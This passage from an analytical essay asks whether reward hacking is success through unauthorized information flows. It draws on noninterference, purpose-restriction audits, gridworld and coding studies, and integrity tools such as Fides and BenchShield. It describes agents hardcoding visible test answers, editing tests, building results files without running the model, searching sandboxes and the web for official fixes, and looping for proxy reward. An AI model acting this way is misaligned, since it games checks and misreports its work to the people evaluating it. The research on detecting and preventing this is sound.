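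The thesis therefore needs the third sense, in which a flow is unauthorized if the designer would have ruled it out had they thought of it. Whether a score reflects skill is then a separate question from whether the agent is at fault. If an agent succeeds through a route the designer forgot to close, its score is weak evidence of skill, even if the agent broke no rule it could have known about.

The third sense has a drawback, which is that it depends on how designers would answer a question nobody asked them. They may disagree, or change their minds after seeing what an agent did. When Zheng and colleagues compared their tool with another, they excluded from the main comparison any finding where the task did not establish whether a channel was authorized. They also let a designer expose answers on purpose by naming the channel in a separate file, because some tasks ask an agent to extract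 answers from a supplied key.

One sentence in a prompt can change what is authorized without changing any information flow. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses five versions of a prompt about the same set of hacks. One instructs the agent to hack at every opportunity, to help test the training environments, and describes this as "helpful, aligned behavior". Another makes passing the grading script the only goal. A third describes the hacks without comment, and the other two condemn them. An agent that used the same hack under all five prompts would cause the same interference each time, but under the first it would be following instructions.

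### A list of channels can be gamed too

Rushby objected that people could follow older security rules to the letter and still defeat their intent, "to the point of being obviously unsecure". He was criticizing the Bell–La Padula model, the most influential set of rules about who may observe or alter which data. The model did not define "observe" and "alter", so a perverse reader could swap their meanings and still comply. It also left out the system's own tables of permissions, and information could leak through changes to them. Defenders replied that a system had to be a "faithful representation" of the model, but they never defined faithfulness.

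Noninterference avoids the first problem because it defines influence by its effects, but it still takes the list of allowed flows as given. Rushby's example is a device that encrypts messages for a network. The message bodies go through an encryption unit, while the headers go through a bypass because the network has to read them. The flow policy requires only that everything pass through one of these two components, so a bypass that let whole messages through unencrypted would satisfy it. Rushby says in a footnote that specifying what the two components must do is "a separate problem."

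The thesis risks a regress, because a list of closed channels is itself a specification that an agent can satisfy to the letter while defeating its purpose. Suppose an agent reaches the answer by a route that the list omits. If this is a hack, it is one because it violates the intention behind the list, which the list was supposed to replace. If it isn't a hack, the thesis implies that agents can exploit any gap the designer overlooked without reward hacking.

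The best reply is that a list of channels is easier to state and check than a reward for everything the designer wants. For the billing task, the list needs entries for two sets of hidden labels, the visible records, one forbidden download and one output file. A reward that captured "entity resolution over noisy billing records", the skill named in the task file, would have to cover every form of good work. A designer can also list only the permitted channels and close the rest by default, as in Rushby's encryption policy, which removes the need to foresee every route. A test can reveal whether such a list closes too much. Zheng and colleagues require at least one honest route to a solution to remain open.

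Experience with real environments is less encouraging. The developers of *Avalon-M1* trained agents in 147 environments and found that 60 of the environments returned some form of the reference answer to the model. They merged 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during the training run, though some fixed broken tasks rather than leaks. Closing everything by default did not always work, because setting up a task often required the network. A default also covers only what the designer's model of the system includes. The service in the Civilization task was part of the sandbox and appeared in none of the task's files, much as the permission tables were outside the Bell–La Padula model.

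The reply is still partly right. When the answer sits in a known file, someone can declare the file closed in one line and run an experiment to check whether its contents matter. For an unforeseen route, somebody has to judge whether the list of closed channels covers it, but that judgement is usually narrower than judging the whole task. For example, deciding whether a web page is a copy of the labels is easier than deciding whether a set of clusters is good work. This may be enough to run a benchmark, but it is not enough to define reward hacking without relying on the designer's intention.

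### The same answer from three places

Suppose the agent in the repository example could find the right fix in the project's later history, in a public write-up online, or in its memory of text seen in pretraining. Copying the fix from any of these sources would produce the same submission and score 1.

The project's version history is the clearest case. The task presents the project as it stood before the repair, so the later record is there by mistake. But a rule against reading the history would be too broad, because programmers routinely read earlier changes to understand code. The designer would need to have barred the use of anything recorded after the task's starting point. *Avalon-M1* enforces this cutoff by rebuilding each repository so that nothing later is reachable. Without a stated cutoff, it is harder to accuse the agent of cheating. In 519 of the 2,698 tasks in one collection,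 the finished implementation was still on the project's main branch, where an agent might come across it during ordinary work.

When developers remove a project's later history from an environment, agents may look for it on the web instead. After the *Avalon-M1* developers did this in one environment, an audit found that agents in 24 of 66 sessions fetched the project or the official change from a code-hosting site. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but a gap this wide suggests that most of the agents' success in those 24 sessions came from what they fetched.

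Whether reading a web page is cheating depends on what the page contains. Library documentation is ordinary help, while the official fix for the bug is the answer itself. A write-up of the bug could be either, since it might explain only the cause or also include the full fix. A designer therefore can't decide which pages to block from their URLs alone.

The billing task's file allows network access but forbids the address where the labels are published. It also includes the reason for the ban and a question for a reviewer about whether the clusters were "inferred from the records, not copied from published labels". The reason and the question still apply if the labels are copied to another site, where the address ban does not. An instruction to the agent would have to be similarly broad, allowing it to search for explanations but forbidding it to use a solution to this task, wherever someone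 has posted it.

Memory is the hardest of the three to close. In a cricket-betting environment, the *Avalon-M1* agents won 61.8% of their bets, while a well-calibrated market implied 57.5%. The developers call this consistent with hindsight from pretraining, though skill at finding good bets could also produce an excess. An agent can remember a result without opening a file or visiting a page, and it may be unable to tell remembering from reasoning. The designer also wants the agent to use most of what it learned in pretraining, such as how programming languages work. The agent might be unable to follow an instruction to ignore one remembered fix.

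The developer who chose the training data could have closed this channel, but the test was often designed by someone else. The test designer would have had to ask the developer, before training, to leave the project's later history out of the data. After training, the designer can still change the task. For example, the *Avalon-M1* developers altered the historical storms in a simulation of catastrophe insurance so that a model could not recognise the seasons.

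Using such a memory does not seem like cheating, even if it inflates the score as much as copying does. It would still count as a reward hack under a broad reading of the thesis, because the designer would have closed the route. It is more natural to limit the thesis to channels the agent draws on during the run, and to treat remembered answers as a fault in the test.

### Permitted information, forbidden use

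Sometimes the designer accepts the flow and objects only to what the agent does with the information. Programming tasks often come with sample tests, which an agent should read and run. They can show, for example, that a program should read dates with the day first. An agent misuses the tests if it instead writes a program that recognises the sample inputs and returns the stored answers.

Noninterference cannot distinguish this agent from an honest one, because the sample tests affect what both write. Forbidding the tests from affecting the agent's output would also rule out honest use of them. Replacing the tests doesn't fully solve the problem, because an honest agent should respond to some changes in the tests, such as a switch to dates with the month first.

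*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* tested eight models on nine programming problems with faulty tests. It counted both edits to the tests and hardcoded answers as reward hacking, including answers copied from a visible example. Of 360 runs without special instructions, 85 were hacks, and 50 of those hacks were hardcoded answers.

Adding a one-line rule against such uses to the prompt lowered the hacking rate from 23.6% to 16.9%, and a policy document lowered it to 9.7%. The document named both kinds of hack, but it reduced hardcoding (from 50 runs to 12) more than test editing (from 35 to 23). A fuller rule can therefore make agents more likely to comply, although some still broke a rule that described exactly what they were doing.

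Zheng and colleagues describe a run in which the misuse went further. The agent had to write a program that decides whether two mathematical answers are equivalent, then use it to score a small language model. The submitted program had memorised the visible development examples, and the agent built the results file from the correct answers without running the language model. The information-flow checks found no violation during the run because the agent had written only files that the task required. Protecting those files would have made the task impossible. A separate model identified the hack by comparing the files with the task's stated purpose.

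### Purpose as part of a plan

Privacy law has the same difficulty. A hospital may let a physician read a medical record for treatment but not for gossip, and reading it looks the same in both cases. In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012), Tschantz, Datta and Wing propose that an action is for a purpose if and only if it is part of a plan for satisfying that purpose as well as possible. They represent the purpose as a reward function, which scores each action in each situation by how far it serves the purpose.

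In their example, a physician takes an X-ray and may send it to a private practice he owns. With probability 0.9, he can diagnose the patient from the X-ray alone. Otherwise he needs his practice's test, which succeeds with probability 0.8. A diagnosis is worth 12, and each step of delay multiplies its value by a factor γ below 1. If the X-ray already allows a diagnosis, sending it away first reduces the value from 12γ to 12γ². No optimal plan for treatment includes this step, so an auditor who sees it in the records can conclude that the physician broke a rule to act only for treatment.

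If the X-ray was inconclusive, sending it is part of the best plan both for treatment and for making money, so an auditor cannot tell from the records which purpose the physician had. Tschantz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to prove compliance with an "only for" rule. Under a "not for" rule, by contrast, the auditor can prove compliance if the actions fit no optimal plan for the forbidden purpose, but cannot prove a violation if they do fit one.

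Under this account, an action is for a purpose if the plan would serve that purpose less well with the action removed and the rest unchanged. The action does not have to be necessary. A physician who could reach a diagnosis through either a specialist or a different scan needs neither in particular, but whichever one he chooses is for diagnosis.

For the sample tests, the permitted purpose could be to write a program that handles all inputs correctly, and the forbidden purpose could be to write one that merely passes the samples. A table of stored answers is optimal for the forbidden purpose but not for the permitted one, so an auditor can identify the misuse. A correct general program is optimal for both, so the auditor can't rule out that the agent cared only about passing, but the designer still gets the program they wanted.

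This reasoning assumes that the agent plans well. If a language model tries to write a general program and makes a mistake, its action is also suboptimal, so the audit would flag it too. An agent may also pursue several purposes at once, such as doing the work correctly and finishing quickly. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) warns that it can then be difficult to tell which purpose an action serves.

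### Planning as if ignorant

*Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, a later paper by Tschantz, Datta and Wing, extends the account from actions to information. They hold that an agent complies with a ban on using some information for a purpose if it plans as though it could not see that information. Their example is an advertising network that has promised not to use visitors' gender for marketing. One advertisement is worth 9 when shown to women and 3 to men, a second is worth the reverse, and a third is worth 7 for everyone. A network that knows the visitor's gender can earn 9. If half of visitors are women and the network plans as though it doesn't know a visitor's gender, each of the first two advertisements is worth 6 on average, so it should show everyone the third.

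In the repository example, an agent that plans as though it could not see the history submits the fix named in the report. The copier submits a different fix in the 30% of tasks where the report is wrong, and an auditor can flag those runs. In the other 70%, it submits the same fix as an honest agent. An auditor using this account can therefore judge some single runs without rerunning the agent on a false history, which noninterference alone does not allow. But the auditor has to know what an agent without the history would have submitted. This is easy with four fixes and one report, and much harder in real software, where honest programmers may write many different repairs.

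Tschantz and colleagues prove that any system that really follows a plan made in ignorance satisfies noninterference. But a system can pass the audit and still have interference. Suppose the third advertisement comes in two equally good versions, and the network shows one to women and the other to men. Each choice fits some optimal plan made in ignorance, but gender still affects what the visitor sees. The choice has no marketing benefit, so they conclude that the network must be using the information for something else. An agent that reads the history and then merely renames a variable would be in a similar position.

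Goguen and Meseguer's definition needs no reward function, but auditing a purpose restriction requires one for the permitted purpose. For the sample tests, that function would measure how well a program handles every possible input. A designer who could compute this could have used it as the reward. The regress therefore returns in a harder form, because the designer now has to specify the whole intention, not just where an answer is located.

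*A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015), which builds on the planning account, describes policies that label each piece of information with the purposes for which people may use it. A designer could likewise label the sample tests "for debugging only", but somebody would still have the harder job of deciding whether a given program respects the label. The usual substitute is to withhold some tests. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* withheld 30% of its tests. A program that only stores the answers to the visible tests should fail the withheld ones because its answers are wrong, and a grader can discover that without tracing where any information went.

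## Specification gaming without any forbidden channel

An agent that fits its code to visible tests games the task using information the designer permitted. If that is reward hacking, the thesis's third premise fails in one direction, because an agent can succeed by hacking without using a closed channel. A defender of the thesis can reply that the designer permitted the agent to use the tests for one purpose but not for another. This reply is harder to make for some older cases from reinforcement learning.

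OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored on average 20% more than human players. It learned only from the game and its score, both of which the researchers meant it to use.

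The points for targets were a shaping reward, which rewards an agent for steps towards a goal. Krakovna and colleagues explain that this reward changed the best policy from finishing the race to going in circles. A designer can avoid the problem by giving every state s a value φ(s) and rewarding each move from s to s′ with γφ(s′) − φ(s), where γ discounts later rewards. With γ = 1, these rewards add up to zero around any loop, so the boat would gain nothing by circling. This fix changes which behaviour earns reward without closing any channel.

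Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents to control some of the cars on a simulated highway with an on-ramp. The agent saw the position and speed of each car it controlled and of the cars directly ahead and behind. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks merged onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp.

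Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the ramp car merges and all 21 cars then travel at 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If it stops and the others travel at 30, the average rises to 20 × 30 / 21 ≈ 28.6, even though the driver of the stopped car never reaches their destination.

In another of their simulations, an agent set social-distancing rules during an epidemic, and its reward left out the political cost of the rules. When the researchers increased testing, the agent had better data about infections. It earned about the same reward but did slightly worse by the true measure. The extra permitted information did not help the designer here because the agent used it to pursue the wrong objective.

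### A boat race for language models

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* updates such cases by converting nine small grid worlds, built to test older learning systems, into text. In five of them, the observed reward, which training can use, differs from a hidden reward that measures what the designers want. The prompt gives the model a map made of characters, the character that represents it, and the four moves it can make, but not the goal or the reward.

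In the Boat Race world, the agent should complete laps of a track. It earns observed reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but it can also earn this reward by stepping back and forth over a single arrow. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes with an algorithm that samples a group of attempts and reinforces those that score better than the rest. They also tested larger models without training them on the task.

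| Policy | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | −24.20 | −23.08 |
| Qwen2.5-14B before training | −35.24 | −28.68 |
| Both models after training | About 22 | Near 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.82 | 21.96 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, given no goal | 24.07 | 48.42 |

The trained models stepped back and forth over one arrow. Training improved their scores on both measures but opened a gap between the two. The 14B run stopped before it had fully converged. The researchers attribute the result to poor exploration. The models found the loop immediately and never tried a full lap, so the algorithm had no laps to reinforce. A small bonus for varied output did not change this, and a larger one made the models incoherent.

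Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps, earned only about 2 points more observed reward than the looping models. Because the difference was so small, the looping models kept the behaviour they found first.

### Rewards that rank policies differently

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives a formal account that covers all of these cases. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect under two reward functions, with later rewards discounted. The two functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

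J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In the Boat Race, the looping models earned about 22 in observed reward and about 0 in hidden reward, while the model told to complete laps earned 6.82 and 21.96. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so the rewards are hackable relative to any set of policies that contains both. Comparing the looping models with Qwen3-235B-Thinking would not show this, because Qwen3-235B-Thinking completes laps and earns more of both rewards.

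Whether two rewards are hackable depends on the set of allowed policies. In the paper's main example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room adds 1 point to the owner's true reward, but the proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. Suppose each policy either always or never cleans a given room. If one policy scores higher than another on the proxy, it scores at least 1 point higher, and the uncounted kitchen can offset at most 1 point of that lead. Its true reward is therefore never lower than the other policy's, so the pair is unhackable.

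This changes if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 by both measures. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 from the proxy but 1 from the true reward, so the proxy ranks the first robot higher even though its true reward is lower.

The paper proves a similar result in general. A stationary policy chooses its actions with fixed probabilities in each state. Over the set of all stationary policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or at least one of them assigns all policies the same value. The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Starting from a policy that gives every action some probability in each state, one can adjust these frequencies slightly in any direction the environment allows. Unless one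 of the two conditions holds, some adjustment raises the policy's value under one reward function and lowers it under the other. Restricting the set to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy does not remove the problem.

The paper states that, for any finite set of policies and any reward function, there is another reward function that is neither constant nor equivalent to the first but is unhackable with it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the condition that the policies' action frequencies do not all lie on one line. If they do, every non-constant reward ranks the policies either in order along the line or in reverse, so any two such rewards give either the same ranking or opposite rankings.

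The definition of hackability uses policies, an environment and two rewards, but no channel. It applies to the boat in the lagoon even though every input was permitted. It can also apply to the repository example if the true reward gives credit only for correct fixes found without the history. The copier then earns 1 from the grader and 0 from the true reward, while the honest solver earns 0.7 from each. However, the designer must then write the ban on the history into the true reward, although the list of closed channels was meant to impose that ban.

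Hackability is also too common to identify reward hacks. Almost every imperfect proxy is hackable over all stationary policies, and the paper says that a hackable pair is far from a guarantee of hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that hackability does not establish whether the resulting policy is beneficial or harmful.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This definition gives a clearer idea of harm, but the result depends on which reference policy is chosen. For example, the looping models earned more hidden reward than their untrained versions but much less than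 Qwen3-235B-Thinking. Like the stricter definition, this one requires no forbidden channel and classifies rewards, whereas the thesis tries to classify individual successes.

### Treating the reward as the leak

A defender of the thesis might reply that information did flow to the looping models. They learned from the reward that stepping back and forth scores well, and a different reward would have produced a different policy. The reward therefore interfered with the policy during training.

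The same is true of any policy that learns from its reward, including an honest solver that learned from its grades to trust the bug report. Counting this flow as a violation would therefore make ordinary learning a violation too.

The defender's claim would still fail if it were narrowed to closing only the flow of information about where the reward departs from the designer's intention, because the looping models never received that information. Their training used only the observed reward. If the designers had wanted something else but kept the observed reward the same, training would have produced the same policies with the same probabilities. The policies therefore satisfied noninterference from the hidden reward.

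This suggests that the boat race went wrong because too little information reached the agent. Noninterference only forbids information flows, so it cannot require that the agent receive more. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its average hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96. But Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored more than twice that without being told the goal, so missing information was not the whole problem.

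Limiting how much the reward reveals, as the Ladder does for leaderboards, would not help much either. The models learned the loop before trying a lap, so a limit strict enough to prevent that would probably have kept them from learning to race too.

### Permitted inputs that should not affect a choice

A more detailed flow rule can capture some hacks that use only permitted inputs. In one test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a customer service model must end each conversation with a link where the customer can rate it. The model could improve its ratings by omitting the link when the customer is angry. It has to detect the customer's mood to do its job, but the mood should not affect whether it shares the link. The researchers measure the hack by how much more often the model omits the link for an angry customer than for a friendly one, which tests for interference from the mood to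 the link.

A designer could therefore specify which inputs may affect which outputs, instead of permitting or forbidding each input outright. This would cover the customer-service hack, even though that task contains no hidden answer. It would not cover the sales test, in which a model short of its quota can log an invalid sale, such as a colleague's. The model should read the emails about that sale and let them affect what it logs, but it has to draw the right conclusion from them.

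An agent can also obey such a rule and still behave badly. In the Absent Supervisor grid world, a short path crosses a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The designers want the agent to avoid the tile either way, so a natural rule is that the supervisor's presence must not affect the route. The large models, tested without training, preferred the short path whether or not the supervisor was there, so they appear to have followed the rule. Yet GPT-5-mini's average observed reward was 28.09 and its hidden reward only 13.39. This is weak evidence of deliberate gaming because the prompt did not mention the penalty.

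Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, describes a case that borders on tampering. A robot can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and it earns proxy reward for each cell that does not look dirty to a sensor. Over 20 layouts, a policy that always covered the dirt averaged 24.0 in proxy reward and 0.0 in true reward, while one that always delivered it averaged 23.9 and 3.6. Covering the dirt causes a false sensor reading, but it is one of the robot's ordinary actions and needs no secret information. Osei penalised covering dirt or finishing an episode with undelivered dirt, and added demonstrations of honest cleaning. The trained robot then stopped covering dirt and delivered two of the four pieces.

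A defender of the thesis could keep the third premise by denying that any of these cases are reward hacking. "Reward hacking" would then mean only success through unauthorized information, and it would no longer cover the boat race, one of its standard examples.

### Searching where there is nothing to find

The thesis also leaves out agents that try to use a closed channel and fail. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models 20 hard tasks from large software projects (Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM). The models could read the code but not change it, and had to propose a fix. Gui blocked the network and removed all project history after each task's starting point so that the official fix could not leak.

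Nearly every model looked for the fix anyway. They usually began with honest work and started searching when they made no progress. They looked for later changes in the history, then for remnants in the underlying storage, and finally for another copy of the code or the hidden tests elsewhere on the machine. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was in a benchmark and that the fix might have been left behind. In another, GLM-5.3 Flash remembered that a fix existed and tried to download it. When every attempt failed, it worked out its own fix.

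Gui compared eight models with Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 showed only one of the listed search patterns, on one task, when it inspected installed packages while repairing a build failure, which Gui considers ordinary engineering. The study did not include GPT or Qwen models. Its main tables show that the behaviour is widespread, but they don't give precise rates because they record only which kinds of search occurred in three runs of each task.

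Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, do give rates. They ran three models on the 113 tasks of DeepSWE, a software benchmark. The same three models judged, by majority vote, whether each run attempted a shortcut and whether the shortcut helped. The table shows the runs without network access, under either the ordinary prompt or one instructing the models to build their own solution.

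| Model | Prompt | Runs with an attempt | Runs where it helped | Tasks solved per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Ordinary | 56.6% | 0.0% | 64.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Own solution | 0.9% | 0.0% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Ordinary | 73.5% | 0.0% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Own solution | 3.8% | 0.3% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Ordinary | 86.7% | 24.0% | 40.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Own solution | 10.3% | 0.9% | 44.8% |

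With the ordinary prompt, GLM and Qwen tried to take a shortcut in most runs and gained nothing. The new prompt almost eliminated these attempts, but the models' success rates rose by only about one percentage point. An evaluator who looked only at scores would have missed the drop in attempts. The judges can make mistakes, and each judged some of its own runs, but on a different benchmark they agreed with human reviewers about attempts 87.8% of the time.

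DeepSeek's helpful shortcuts presumably came from memory, since the researchers had removed the other sources. The researchers count writing code from a remembered solution as a shortcut, whereas Gui treats it as honest work.

In a properly sealed environment, the agent cannot see any record of the official fix, so flow analysis finds no violation and correctly concludes that no leak contributed to the agent's score. But the agent's failed searches for the fix are important evidence about whether to trust it in a less secure environment. An evaluator can investigate this by running the replacement test on the same model in a copy of the environment where the history is open. The result would show what the model does when a search succeeds, and the failed searches give some warning of it beforehand.

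Incentive analysis can also fail to explain why an agent searches for leaks in a sealed environment. A causal influence diagram of that environment would show no value in searching, because there is nothing to find. To explain the attempts, the diagram has to include the agent's uncertainty about whether the environment leaks.

Suppose an agent in the repository example thinks there is a 5% chance that the history contains the right fix. Finding the fix would raise its expected score from 0.7 to 1, so searching adds 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 to its expected score. If the bug report were useless and the agent had to guess, searching would add 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0375. A search that takes little effort can therefore be worthwhile even when it will probably fail, especially on hard tasks. This fits Gui's finding that harder tasks tended to draw attempts from more models, and that the two tasks with no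 attempts were among the easiest by Gui's measure.

Gui instead calls the searching a shortcut learned in training environments that leaked their answers. This is plausible and compatible with the calculation, because such training would teach a model to expect leaks. But Gui did not compare models trained with and without leaks, so the study cannot establish where the habit came from.

### The effect of reasoning training

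Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of training. They compared four pairs of models, each consisting of a model and a version of it trained to reason with reinforcement learning. The pairs were DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two versions of OLMo 3. None of the eight test settings required the model to find a hidden answer.

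In every pair, the second model gamed the tests more often, at a rate 32% to 170% higher than the first model's. The smallest rise was in the OLMo pair, whose first model had already learned from examples of reasoning. The average rise was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training consisted of coding and mathematics problems.

Both models had the same channels in each test, so one could not predict the difference from a description of what they could see. Some of the difference may reflect ability rather than willingness. The models without reasoning training had trouble making progress in the more complicated settings, and a model that cannot get far enough to submit an answer cannot game the check on it. The researchers also could not determine whether the training had rewarded similar exploits or encouraged a style of reasoning that makes exploits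 easier to find.

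## Enforcing the boundary in real training and test environments

Replacement tests need many runs and measure an agent's general behaviour, so a designer who wants to block a leak as it happens, or to vouch for a single score, needs a method that works during the run. The usual method is taint tracking, which labels data by origin and carries the labels forward as programs process the data.

In the repository example, the project history would get the label "forbidden". The output of any command that reads the history would get the same label, as would any file made from that output. When a program combines data from two sources, the result gets the labels of both. A final check would reject any submission labeled "forbidden".

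In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow each instruction and record which inputs affect which outputs. This doesn't work inside a language model, where every word may depend on everything in the context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label propagation through language models an open problem and says that, for now, one can only assume that the output carries the labels of all the inputs. A single labeled line in the history then labels everything the agent writes afterwards, as in Garby and colleagues' language.

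Taint tracking would therefore flag the idle reader along with the copier and the checker, but not the honest solver. A label shows only that influence was possible, although a missing label is strong evidence of noninterference if the tracker covers every route.

Some newer methods try to narrow this gap. *GIF* (2026) slightly alters the model's numerical representation of one part of the context and measures how much the output probabilities change. This describes the effect of small changes, whereas a replacement test substitutes an entirely different fix. Wen (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, examines records of finished runs for signs that untrusted text influenced later actions, even if the agent reworded it or stored it in memory between sessions. Both methods drop the cautious assumption that everything in the context matters, so they flag less but can miss real influence.

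### Fides

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, take the cautious approach and try to limit how far the labels spread. Their system, Fides, protects agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. Each piece of data has one label for who may read it and another for whether its source is trusted. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both. A fixed program checks the labels before the agent takes a consequential action, such as sending a message. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes experimental versions of this system in two of the company's agent products.

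When a tool returns data that would add a restriction to the agent's context, Fides stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also have a second model, which has no tools, answer a question about the contents. That answer is also stored in a variable, but a designer can limit its form and let the main model see it. For example, the designer might allow a yes-or-no answer because it carries at most one bit.

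On a benchmark of prompt injections, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent with no label checks, and none succeeded against any agent with the checks. On office tasks without attacks, the checks cut the basic agent's success rate from 75% to 37%, while Fides with the same checks achieved 59%. On travel tasks, the basic agent with checks succeeded more often than Fides (73% against 41%), because the rules still allowed most of the tools it needed.

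Fides guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. For any fixed sequence of tool calls, secret data cannot change public data. But secret data can affect which calls the agent makes, so someone who sees the calls may learn something about that data. Costa and colleagues consider full noninterference too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid any action with public effects once the agent had called a tool that might read secret data.

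This gap matters in the repository example. Suppose Fides hid the history in a variable and rejected any submission that carried its label. The agent could not submit the variable's contents, but it might still see yes-or-no answers about them. Each answer reveals at most one bit, which is too little to carry an attacker's instructions. But the secret here is only two bits, so two well-chosen questions would identify the right fix.

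### An untrusted agent

Fides assumes that the model and its instructions are trustworthy and that attacks arrive in the data. With reward hacking, the designer distrusts the agent itself. Some of the protection still applies, because the label checks run outside the model and don't depend on its judgement. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to the command line. In tests where attackers fully controlled the model's output after an injection, no attack succeeded. Flowsh labels each command's result by the files and network responses the command actually read, rather than everything it could have read. On Terminal-Bench, it required approval 22.5 times less often per completed task than a permissive sandbox that required approval for anything it could not guarantee was safe, but its completion rate was 9.7 points lower.

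Fides's trust labels are less useful, because Fides trusts any action the model chose after reading only trusted data. An agent may decide to edit its tests without any malicious input, and Fides would trust that edit. If the designer labelled everything the agent produced as untrusted, the check would reject the edit but also the agent's submission. The designer therefore needs a rule that treats the agent as a source of taint but lets its influence reach the grader at one declared point.

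### BenchShield's seven dimensions

Zheng and colleagues built BenchShield on this principle. It divides a run into setup, the agent's work, the handoff of the submission, grading, collection of the reward, and the release of results. A score is sound if seven conditions hold, which they call integrity dimensions.

| Dimension | What must hold |
|---|---|
| I1: observation | The agent cannot see protected material |
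| I2: authority | The agent cannot control anything that belongs to the grader |
| I3: handoff | The agent's work reaches the grader only through the declared files |
| I4: reward provenance | The reported score comes from the grader's own output |
| I5: failure handling | A crash, timeout or malformed result never counts as a pass |
| I6: release and reset | Feedback, logs and leftover files do not reveal protected material or affect later runs |
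| I7: semantic adequacy | A pass means what the benchmark intends it to mean |

I1 is a secrecy condition, and I2 to I4 are integrity conditions. Zheng and colleagues wrote I1 to I6 into a small formal model and used a program to check that the model's safe configurations never violate them. They did not try to formalise I7, which BenchShield records as a question for a reviewer.

Before any agent runs, BenchShield reads the task's files and builds a graph of which components can read or change which others. It then traces four kinds of taint through the graph: the agent's control, protected information, failures, and leftovers from earlier runs. An exposure is any path that lets taint reach a place it must not go. Over five attempts per task, this static check found the complete route of 77% to 100% of the recorded exploits, depending on the benchmark. An earlier tool, BenchJack, found 23%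 to 94%.

During a run, probes in the surrounding infrastructure record events such as the agent seeing or changing a protected file. Other questions depend on meaning, for instance whether a downloaded file contained the answers. BenchShield sends these to separate language models, which can attach a label and evidence but can't alter the recorded events. The run then receives one of four verdicts:

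- **Checked:** the run and its evidence passed every check that applied.
- **VectorExposed:** the task had an open forbidden path, but nothing suggests that the agent used it.
- **AgentViolation:** the agent used a forbidden path or tried to.
- **Inconclusive:** evidence is missing or contradictory, or the tool does not support the case.

An attempt is enough for an AgentViolation verdict, so the idle reader would receive one, and so would an agent that searched for the answer and failed to find it. The verdict concerns what the agent did and doesn't establish interference. Zheng and colleagues also exclude noninterference between roles from their claim. When several agents in a benchmark hold private information, BenchShield treats them as one untrusted agent unless the task defines separate roles. It does not check whether one agent's secrets affect what another does.

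### Exposure and use in recorded runs

To test the tool, Zheng and colleagues had people review 456 runs, drawn from more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks. The reviewers found reward hacking in 314 (69%). That percentage does not estimate how often agents hack, because the researchers kept only runs with complete records and included some exploits that people had deliberately elicited. Terminal-Bench 3 alone supplied 383 of the 456 runs.

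The sample is more informative about how hacks develop. The first attempt usually followed honest work and came at a median of 60% of the way through a run, while the first success came at a median of 76%. Many hacks combined several violations in sequence. Seeing protected material was the first step in these sequences 69 times and the last step only 4 times, so a breach of secrecy was often a means to another violation.

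The researchers then tested whether BenchShield could distinguish exposure from use. They ran it on 34 honest runs of safe tasks, 50 honest runs of exposed tasks, and 60 replays of recorded exploits. It returned Inconclusive for 18 of these 144 runs and gave the right verdict for 121 of the other 126, for a reported accuracy of 96%. If inconclusive verdicts count as failures, accuracy is 84%. BenchShield marked no exploits as Checked, but it marked three honest runs as violations.

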